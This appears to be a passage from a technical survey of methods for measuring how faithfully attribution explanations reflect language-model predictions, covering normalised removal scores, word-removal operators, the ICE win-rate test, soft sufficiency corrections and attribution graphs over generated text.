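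Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They also point out that adding a constant to a measure and multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks explanations, provided both constants are fixed for a given model and input. Normalisation changes a measure only in this way, so it cannot settle a disagreement between the two measures. They think the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose.

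### The cost of finding the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries every order of removal. A text of 12 words has 479,001,600 orders, and Edin and colleagues used this version only on texts up to that length. The model's output depends only on which words are missing, so they could have run the model once for each of the 4,096 subsets of 12 words, which takes much less computation. But the number of subsets doubles with each additional word.

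For longer texts they used beam search, which builds up the order one word at a time. At each step, the program extends each order it has kept with every remaining word in turn, adds up the falls so far, and keeps the best $B$ candidates. They ran the search once for the upper limit and once for the lower. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for plain AOPC.

If $B$ is too small, the search can miss the true limit. With $B=1$ on the OR model, all four features look equally useless at the first step. If the search happens to keep $x_3$, it removes $x_4$ next and ends with an upper limit of 0.4 instead of 0.6. An attribution method could then get a normalised score above 1.

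Edin and colleagues therefore recommend doubling $B$ until the limits stop changing. A value of 5 was enough on four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a dataset of news articles, needed 1,000. They suspect that the news classifiers respond only when several words disappear together, but did not test this.

With $B=5$, the search on BERT took about a minute for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text, using an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A thousand texts of 512 tokens would take nearly a week on one processor. The limits do not depend on the attribution method, so researchers can reuse them for every method they test on the same model and texts, but a different perturbation operator would require a new search.

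### Twelve classifiers

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available classifiers. Six were versions of BERT or its close relative RoBERTa, each trained on one of three sentiment datasets (Yelp, IMDB and SST2). Three others, based on BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, classified AG-News articles by topic. The last three, based on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, classified the relation between two sentences from the SNLI dataset. The eight attribution methods included LIME, occlusion, integrated gradients, attention and DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through all the components of a transformer.

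On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, an exact search found that the upper limit on the removal score was around 0.3 for the RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for the BERT trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa but poor for the BERT. The models differ in both architecture and training data, so the gap does not show which matters more.

To see how much normalisation changes the results, Edin and colleagues ranked the models and the methods before and after it and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. These are the results on the longer texts:

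| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

For comprehensiveness on AG-News, only about 62 per cent of model pairs kept their order, compared with 95 per cent of method pairs. This is the most striking result, but it comes from only three models, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

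The paper describes normalisation as consistently affecting the rankings of models more than those of methods across all datasets, but SNLI is an exception. On SNLI, normalisation changed the sufficiency ranking of the methods but not that of the models. On SST2, the comprehensiveness correlations for models and methods are practically equal. Across the three sentiment datasets, normalisation hardly changed which models ranked highest on comprehensiveness but changed the sufficiency rankings much more.

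Normalisation preserves the ranking of methods on any single text, but it can change their ranking overall. The final score is an average over many texts, and normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Suppose method A leads method B by 0.05 on a text where the limits are 0.1 apart, and B leads A by 0.1 on a text where they are 0.8 apart. B has the higher raw average. After normalisation, A's lead becomes 0.5 and B's becomes 0.125, so A has the higher average.

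Text length also affects removal scores. Edin and colleagues saw larger changes on short texts and suggest that long texts contain many words the model ignores. The linear models show a similar effect. Adding 96 irrelevant features to each brings their comprehensiveness to 0.990 and 0.996 and shrinks the gap from 0.15 to 0.006, although the models use the original four features exactly as before.

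Some differences between models remain after normalisation. DecompX, the best method on the longer Yelp reviews, had a normalised comprehensiveness there of 0.75 for the BERT trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa trained on IMDB. All the other methods also did substantially worse on this RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that this model violates an assumption the methods share, such as that words contribute independently, but they did not examine its internal workings. The comparison also uses only one trained copy of each network, and they warn that copies trained from different random starting points can have different limits.

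### What happens to earlier comparisons

Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compare AOPC across models. They say the findings may be misleading, but they did not recompute any of them. Five of the studies propose ways of training models to be more interpretable, and their findings seem the most likely to be affected. If the training makes a model rely on fewer words, it changes something like $f_1$ into something like $f_2$, and comprehensiveness rises even if the explanations are no more accurate.

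The criticism applies less to *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022), although that study is on the list. Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT on one dataset and explained its predictions on others, and they had already adjusted their scores for the model's output on an empty input. For a model trained on Yelp, the comprehensiveness of DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activity with that on a reference input, rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The random baseline rose too, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLIFT scored 0.04 above it on all three datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras themselves called the increases misleading and recommended reporting a random baseline.

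Edin and colleagues do not discuss the 2020 result on CNNs, but it probably has the same weakness. This is an inference, because that study measured F1 over a whole test set instead of the score on each text. On e-SNLI, InputXGradient with the L2 norm left an average F1 of 0.316 on the CNN and 0.371 on BERT, but the CNN also started lower, at 0.768 against 0.892. The two models therefore kept nearly the same share of their starting F1, 0.41 and 0.42. The CNN is ahead again, at 0.25 against 0.28, if we first subtract a floor of about 0.167, which is roughly the F1 of a classifier that gives every text the same label. Neither calculation uses the true limits, so the CNN's advantage is uncertain but not refuted.

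Other faithfulness measures may not solve the problem. Some count how many words a researcher must remove before the predicted label changes, and that count will be lower for a model that relies on few words. Another, sensitivity-$n$, requires the attributions of any $n$ features to add up to the effect of removing them together. No explanation of a single OR pair can meet this requirement for both $n=1$ and $n=2$, because removing either feature alone has no effect, so both attributions must be 0, but removing both has an effect of 1, so the attributions must add up to 1.

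### Cheaper corrections and larger models

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) warned against careless comparisons of comprehensiveness and sufficiency across models, and proposed rescaling them by the "null difference", the fall in the model's output when the input is empty. Chrysostomou and Aletras adopted this correction. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead uses the gap between the results of removing the least important words first and removing the most important words first. This gap should be close to zero for random importance scores.

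These corrections need few extra runs of the model, but they do not fix the example of the two linear models. In both, removing the features in random order gives an average AOPC of 0.625, and the output falls from 1 to 0 when the input is empty. The corrected comprehensiveness scores are:

| Correction | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divide by the original output | 0.75 | 0.90 |
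| Divide by the null difference | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Subtract the score of a random order | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| Subtract sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Rescale between the limits | 1 | 1 |

Even so, Edin, first author on the normalisation paper, chose one of the options that need little computation for larger models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient methods on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and divides the scores by the original output. It leaves out perturbation methods such as LIME because they need too much computation. One of its datasets, BoolQ, averages 1,184 tokens per text, so a beam search with $B=5$ would need about 7 million runs of the model for each text.

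Dividing by the output is good enough for ranking methods on each model, which was the paper's purpose, but not for comparing models. On BoolQ, the paper's own method has a sufficiency of 0.10 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.49 on the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama may be harder to explain, or its sufficiency scores may have a higher lower limit.

In the same paper, Edin, Christensen and colleagues give a reason to expect large models to contain interactions like those in the OR model. When two positions in a text carry similar information, weakening the attention to one shifts attention to the other, and the output hardly changes. They found this in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. They measured it in attention scores, so this result does not directly show how far the limits for removing words move.

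*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency as unnormalised falls in the answer's log-probability. Logarithms make the range even less uniform, because a fall in log-probability has no fixed maximum. A drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.09 counts as 2.3, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.009 counts as 4.6, although the probability itself falls by 0.81 and 0.89. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a different distortion, in which methods with larger average scores keep more of the words during the test.

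Differing limits may even affect comparisons within one model. When Edin, Christensen and colleagues scored explanations computed from the activity at each layer of three models, every method did worse in the top layers. They could not tell whether the explanations became less faithful there or the limits changed from layer to layer.

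## Seven language models under two ways of removing words

Removing words damages the text, and rescaling the resulting scores between a model's own limits does not repair it. A classifier trained on whole reviews has probably never seen anything like "Offers that combination of and". In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much this damage matters for seven decoder models. They removed words in two ways and compared every explanation with randomly chosen words.

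### Strange inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when replacing words creates an out-of-distribution input, the change in the model's output may not reflect anything the model learned from its data, which is what people expect an explanation to show. The usual objection to such inputs is that nobody can tell whether lost information or strangeness lowered the score. They think this objection is too weak, because for one trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output.

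One example is a BERT that classifies the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token, so every explanation compares the word with the same input, a lone mask. The training data never contained that input, so the model's output for it depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Suppose "good" gets a probability of 0.95 for "positive". If the lone mask gets 0.90, the importance of "good" is 0.05, but if the mask gets 0.20, the importance is 0.75.

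The way words are removed affects how strange the input becomes. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, removed the same random tokens in five ways, and compared the models' accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked attention to their positions. For BERT on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, setting the embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking did.

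Hase and colleagues then trained new copies of the models on both ordinary texts and versions with most of the words removed. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Explanation scores also changed. On BoolQ, random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best, had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with the standard models and 31.6 with the new ones. They think high scores are easier to get on standard models because strange inputs more easily push the models' confidence to 0 or 1.

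### Models without a mask token

BERT learned to fill in masks during its original training, but decoders learn from unbroken text and usually have no mask token. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how this affects two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and one general instruction-following model. An altered SST-2 sentence counted as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99 per cent of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods used to choose the words to replace.

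| Replacement for the chosen words | Out-of-distribution, instruction model | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| A mask or unknown-word marker | 93–100% | 0–1.8% |
| New words from a second language model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The instruction model is closer to what most people use, and for that model a marker makes nearly every sentence strange. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore recommend the last option, in which a second model, the editor, rewrites the highlighted words to try to flip the prediction. The best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest words rewritten. On SST-2, with the fine-tuned Gemma and one of their editors, the plain gradient needed 33.5 per cent of the tokens on average, random choice 44.6 per cent and integrated gradients 45.7 per cent, so integrated gradients was no better than random choice.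 The test keeps the text fluent, but it identifies words that could change the answer if replaced, and the result also depends on the editor's skill.

### How ICE scores an explanation

ICE, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, keeps the words an attribution method ranks highest and applies an operator to the rest. Basu and Chakraborty used two operators. Deletion drops the other words. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out tokens on a blacklist of words that give away the label. The score is called normalised score retention (NSR):

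$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_o^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the original text, $s(x_o^r)$ is its score after operator $o$ has changed everything except the highlighted words $r$, and $s(\emptyset)$ is its score for an empty text. A value of 1 means the highlighted words preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means they score no higher than an empty text. NSR equals 1 minus the ratio of sufficiency to the null difference.

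The next step is to draw 50 random sets with the same number of words and compute NSR for each. The win rate is the share of random sets that score lower than the explanation:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{NSR}(r) > \text{NSR}(r_i)\big]$$

Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model scores at 0.78 for "positive". The empty text scores 0.50. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive".

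| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Model's score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The same explanation of the same prediction retains half as much under infill. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60 per cent, weakly faithful from 55 to 60, near-random from 50 to 55 and "anti-faithful" below 50. They label the infill result "weakly faithful", but 68 per cent is faithful on their scale, so the verdict in this example should not change even though the number changes a lot.

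ERASER already included a row of random scores, but ICE repeats the comparison with random word sets many times for every text. Because each comparison uses the same model and text, the win rate also avoids most of the problems caused by model-specific score limits. Normalisation does not affect the win rate either, unless the empty text scores higher than the original, which makes the denominator negative and reverses the ranking of word sets.

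The comparison with random sets corrects less well for the strangeness of the damaged text. Random sets also leave damaged text, so any effect common to all sets of that size cancels out, but some sets leave a readable phrase and others leave scattered fragments. On GPT-2 with 100 SST-2 sentences, attention's win rate was 59.8 per cent under deletion and about 13 per cent when either of two markers replaced the other words. If the markers had only made every text equally uninformative, the win rate should have been near 50 per cent. Tied scores count as losses and may explain part of the drop. Basu and Chakraborty call the masked outputs degenerate and do not use masking for decoders. They describe infill as an in-distribution alternative, but it can produce phrases such as "gorgeous a seductive an", and they acknowledge that any operator creates inputs unlike the training data.

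### The English results

The seven models are GPT-2, LFM2, Llama-3.2, Llama-3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Basu and Chakraborty ran each on 500 texts from each of four datasets: SST-2, the longer IMDB reviews, e-SNLI and AG News. They kept the top 20 per cent of tokens according to attention, averaged over all layers and heads, or according to gradients. These are the win rates for attention, with deletion before the slash and infill after it:

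| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
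| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest change is for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention falls from 86.4 per cent under deletion to 42.6 per cent under infill. The gradient method barely changes on the same model and texts, from 83.7 to 83.4 per cent. Infill therefore lowered the score for the particular words that attention picked, and did not make the model's answers useless in general. A researcher choosing between the two methods would prefer attention under deletion and gradients under infill.

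This case is unusual. On the three short-text datasets, the median difference between deletion and infill is 1.7 points. The mean is 4.6 points, or 2.7 without Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI. On IMDB, infill gives the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it more than replacing the words does.

They report that the choice of operator changes the verdict in 5 of the 28 combinations, counting a change whenever the win rate crosses 55 per cent. The count would be 3 with a threshold of 50 per cent and 6 with a threshold of 60. Under infill, the win rate falls in four of the five cases and rises in one, Llama-3.1 on IMDB. Three of the changes are only 6 to 8 points, so the two Llama cases, with changes of 44 and 23 points, are stronger evidence that the verdict depends on the operator.

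The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the operator. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient method's win rate was 14.7, 24.0 and 68.6 per cent under three prompts. GPT-2 was right 31 to 34 per cent of the time on this three-way task, which is no better than guessing.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results under both operators and treating agreement as strong evidence. Agreement helps, but the operators share some weaknesses because both keep the highlighted words and remove the rest. For example, if the model's answer depends on "not" and "bad" together, a method that ranks only "not" in the top 20 per cent may score poorly under both.

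### Is a win rate below 50 per cent worse than random?

Across both attribution methods, 18 of the 56 English deletion results are below 50 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty describe these explanations as worse than random and warn that they actively mislead users. But a random explanation would score about 50 per cent on average, so if all 56 results came from random words, we would expect about 28 to fall below 50 per cent, more than the 18 they found.

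A result more than about 2.6 points below 50 is unlikely to be due to chance. A random explanation is equally likely to take any rank among the 50 random sets, so its win rate on one text is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. Averaging over 500 texts reduces this to about 1.3 points, so 95 per cent of such averages should fall within 2.6 points of 50. Six of the 18 results lie in that range.

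Some explanations did score worse than random words, but the paper's confidence intervals support only about half of the 18 reported cases. For win rates of 15.8, 34.2 and 86.4 per cent, the intervals extend 4.3 to 5.5 points either way. With a margin of about 5 points, 9 of the 18 results can't be distinguished from 50 per cent. The other 9 range from 29.5 to 44.2 per cent. That is far more than chance would produce, since only one or two of 56 random explanations would fall even 4.3 points below 50. Eight of these nine come from gradients, and the ninth is attention for GPT-2 on IMDB.

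For Llama-3.1 on "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method selected "a" instead of the adjectives, and its win rate was zero. Unsigned gradient scores can also rank opposing words highly, and keeping those words would lower the score more than keeping random ones.

In very short texts, the chance level falls below 50 per cent, because a random set may be identical to the explanation and a tie counts as a loss. The five-word film example has only ten possible pairs, so one random draw in ten should match the explanation. A random pair would therefore have an expected win rate of at most 45 per cent. Even the best pair would average about 90 per cent, so the 92 per cent under deletion is close to the highest result one could expect. Ties hardly matter in a text of 25 tokens, which has 53,130 possible sets of five.

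ICE also computes a p-value for each text:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets with NSR at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random sets}}$$

A small p-value means that the explanation did better than random sets. The test is one-sided, so it cannot show that an explanation did worse, and it can miss explanations that did better. In a separate test on BERT, with 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Basu and Chakraborty correct for testing many texts at once, and after this correction either none of 500 texts or at least 50 count as significant. On SST-2 they report 11.4 per cent of texts as significant for LIME and 0 per cent for integrated gradients, attention and gradients, though some explanations with these three methods may still have been better than chance.

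### Other languages and human reasons

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the sentiment test in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. Under deletion, attention's win rates ranged from 15.8 per cent for GPT-2 in French to 82.7 per cent for Qwen 2.5 in German, and no model was best in every language. The rates again depended on how words were removed. For DeepSeek in German, attention's win rate fell from 43.2 per cent under deletion to 12.0 per cent under infill.

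These datasets contain different kinds of text, so the differences may have little to do with language. To check, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English SST-2 sentences into French and German. GPT-2's win rate was then 37.6 per cent in French and 34.1 in German, compared with 15.8 and 52.4 on the native datasets. German's large lead became a small lead for French, so they do not rank the languages. The French figure is also doubtful, because GPT-2 with attention scored 49.0 per cent in French at the same 20 per cent length in their test of different explanation lengths, and they do not explain the difference.

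On e-SNLI, explanations for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral did not have clearly higher win rates when their highlighted tokens overlapped more with those that people had marked as reasons. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was between −0.02 and 0.04 for both attribution methods. Each calculation used 351 to 493 texts, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14 but not a much smaller one.

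The near-zero result fits the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, but it could also have another cause. People marked the reasons for the correct label, whereas ICE tests the words behind the model's own answer. GPT-2 gets about two-thirds of these texts wrong, so for most of them the human marks support a different answer from GPT-2's.

### Changing the model instead of the test

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on them. An early method, ROAR, removes the words an explanation highlights from the training texts and retrains the model, once for every attribution method. This takes a lot of computation, and the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the label. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by fine-tuning one copy of the model on randomly masked inputs. It then removes a random part of the highlighted words,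 never more than the share of the input masked in fine-tuning (10 per cent by default), and averages the change in the copy's accuracy over 50 removals.

To test whether this improves the measurement, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking much better than ordinary removal scores on images. On text, with small LSTMs and transformers of two to four layers, ordinary scores did almost as well. Masking 10 per cent of the input cut an image classifier's accuracy from 73.2 to 41.8 per cent, but an LSTM's accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 82.5 to 79.8 per cent. They therefore recommend simpler measures for many language tasks. That advice may not apply to ICE's models, which are much larger and are tested with 80 per cent of the text removed instead of 10. Gemma's response to deleted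 words also suggests that instruction models are more sensitive.

Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity tests whether the model would be faithful if it understood damaged inputs, while ICE tests the model as deployed. F-Fidelity takes the explanation from the original model but scores it on a fine-tuned copy. If fine-tuning teaches the copy to use several clues where the original relied on one, an accurate explanation of the original may get a low score. Testing the unmodified model is therefore better for auditing a model already in use. But users rarely send that model texts with four-fifths of the words missing, and, as Hase and colleagues argue, its response to such texts may still depend more on chance features of its training than on what it learned about the task.

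A developer who has not yet released a model can avoid this conflict by training the model to handle missing words and deploying that same model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa. In each training batch, they left half the texts whole and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. They then used a statistical test to look for signs that masked test inputs were still unfamiliar to the model. They counted an explanation as faithful only if masking its top words hurt accuracy more than masking random words. Across 16 datasets, explanation methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful because they no longer relied on unfamiliar inputs. The results apply only to models trained this way, so they don't show whether an explanation of an ordinary RoBERTa is faithful.

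*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the original training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. Diffusion language models learn to restore masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The mask token therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", which ordinary decoders have no way to represent. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

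Madsen, Ismail and colleagues explain an output using integrated gradients, with the mask's embedding as the reference input. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token are states the model trained on, although they describe the whole path that way. The points in between are mixtures of the two embeddings, and these mixtures never occur in a text. Using a familiar reference also does not guarantee faithful scores. The four interpretability measures they report all concern the model's internal concepts. They do not include a test of the word scores that compares the effect of masking the top-ranked words with that of masking random words.

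## Attribution for text that a model generates

ICE ran on models that generate text, but each of its explanations was for a single label. When a model writes a passage, a researcher first has to choose which part to explain. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, lets the researcher explain anything from one token to the whole response.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn a passage into one number by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens:

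$$S(x') = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x')$$

Here $x'$ is the altered input and $y$ is the fixed original output of $\ell$ tokens. For a one-token output, the average is the log-probability of a label. Averaging makes long and short outputs comparable, but it can hide an important change. Suppose removing a sentence cuts the probability of one number in a 20-token answer from 0.9 to 0.09 without changing the probabilities of the other tokens. The average log-probability falls by only 0.12, whereas explaining the number by itself would show the full fall of 2.3.

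In the formula, each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$. Suppose a model reads the film review from earlier and writes "The reviewer liked the film. It is worth seeing." Removing "entertainment" from the review may hardly change the probability of the second sentence, because the review influenced that sentence indirectly, through the first, which is still there.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to attribute text that a model generates. A researcher can remove one piece at a time, keep the rest of the text fixed and measure how the probabilities of the later pieces change. This explains the particular text a user sees and needs about one run of the model per piece. Alternatively, the model can generate the rest again after each change, which shows whether it would have continued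 differently but takes far more computation. The paper's method, AttriCoT, keeps the text fixed and scores the influence of every piece of the prompt and the reasoning on every later piece.

### Soft removal

Huang and Chan start from two measures by Zhao and Shan that use an explanation's scores as probabilities. If a token has a score of 0.8, its embedding has an 80 per cent chance of staying in the input, and otherwise it becomes zero. The model then predicts the next token, and the Hellinger distance measures how far its probabilities for the whole vocabulary are from the original ones. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

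Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be this distance when each token stays with probability $s_i$, and $D_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when it stays with probability $1-s_i$. $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Then:

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0} \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both. The problem is that the scores also determine how much of the input remains. Suppose method A finds the two important words in "rare combination of entertainment", while method B gives every word the same high score:

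| Word | A, original | B, original | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| combination | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| of | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| entertainment | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Words kept on average | 1.36 | 3.24 | 2 | 2 |

With the original scores, B keeps each important word 81 per cent of the time and A only 64 per cent, so B will probably do better on sufficiency even though it has not identified anything. B also gains on comprehensiveness, because that test removes more words when the scores are high.

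Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each explanation so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

In the example, the target $\pi$ is 0.5, which requires an $\alpha$ of 0.5 for A and about 3.29 for B. Both now keep two words on average, and A keeps the important ones more often. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

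The correction equalises only the amount of text. A third method with scores of 0.99 and 0.0001 would rank the words exactly as A does, but at the same target it would keep the important ones about 99 per cent of the time instead of 80. Huang and Chan consider this difference desirable because they want scores to work as well-calibrated probabilities of importance, but it may not matter to a reader who only needs a ranking.

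Only the probabilities are "soft". Each draw removes some words completely by setting their embeddings to zero, so the altered inputs can still be out-of-distribution, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

### How the rankings changed

They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two generation datasets. For generated passages, they computed the measures at every fifth token and averaged them. The methods included Value Zeroing, which blanks a token's representation inside the network, and Grad-ELLM, their own combination of gradients and attention. These are the sufficiency results for Llama on IMDb reviews:

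| Method | Words kept on average, original | Soft sufficiency, original | Soft sufficiency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| InputXGradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

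Random scores drop from second place to last. Attention and Value Zeroing, which kept the fewest words, rise from the bottom to the top. The two sufficiency columns are on different scales because the corrected one covers many targets.

Across all five datasets, no method clearly leads on corrected sufficiency. Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, where it scores 2.398, while most other results in the study are below 1. Without BoolQ, it falls to fourth. On Mistral, it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset, which gives it an advantage over methods run with fixed settings.

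Grad-ELLM also loses its lead on Llama in a second version of the test. Normally the model recomputes its attention after the test removes words, so it can attend to others instead. When Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their original values, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine on comprehensiveness for Llama, though it stayed first for Mistral.

On SST-2 with Llama, the methods beat random scores only when roughly half the words or more remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs the surrounding context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either explanation would be a concern for tests like ICE, which keep only 20 per cent of the tokens.

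### Passing influence through the generated text

Huang and Chan's test treats each generated token separately. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace how the prompt affects an answer through the text generated in between. Their baseline, which they call row attribution, applies an ordinary attribution method to the target, discards the scores of earlier generated text and adds up the prompt's scores.

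Their method, CAGE, keeps the scores of the generated text too. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. Consider a prompt with two sentences, "A box holds 3 red pens and 4 blue pens" (P1) and "Each pen costs 2 dollars" (P2). The model writes "There are 7 pens" (G1) and then "They cost 14 dollars" (G2). Suppose the direct influences are:

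| Generated sentence | From P1 | From P2 | From G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| G2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Row attribution gives P1 a score of 0.1 and P2 a score of 0.4 for the final answer, as if the number of pens hardly mattered. CAGE adds the influence that arrives through G1. P1 gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and P2 gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. For longer texts, a matrix $A$ of all the direct influences gives the totals over every path:

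$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because text can only influence what comes later.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using five base methods and three datasets. To measure faithfulness, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and recorded the probability of the original output. A smaller area under the curve of these probabilities indicates a more faithful attribution. They also used a variant that accounts for the size of the scores. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11 to 16 per cent.

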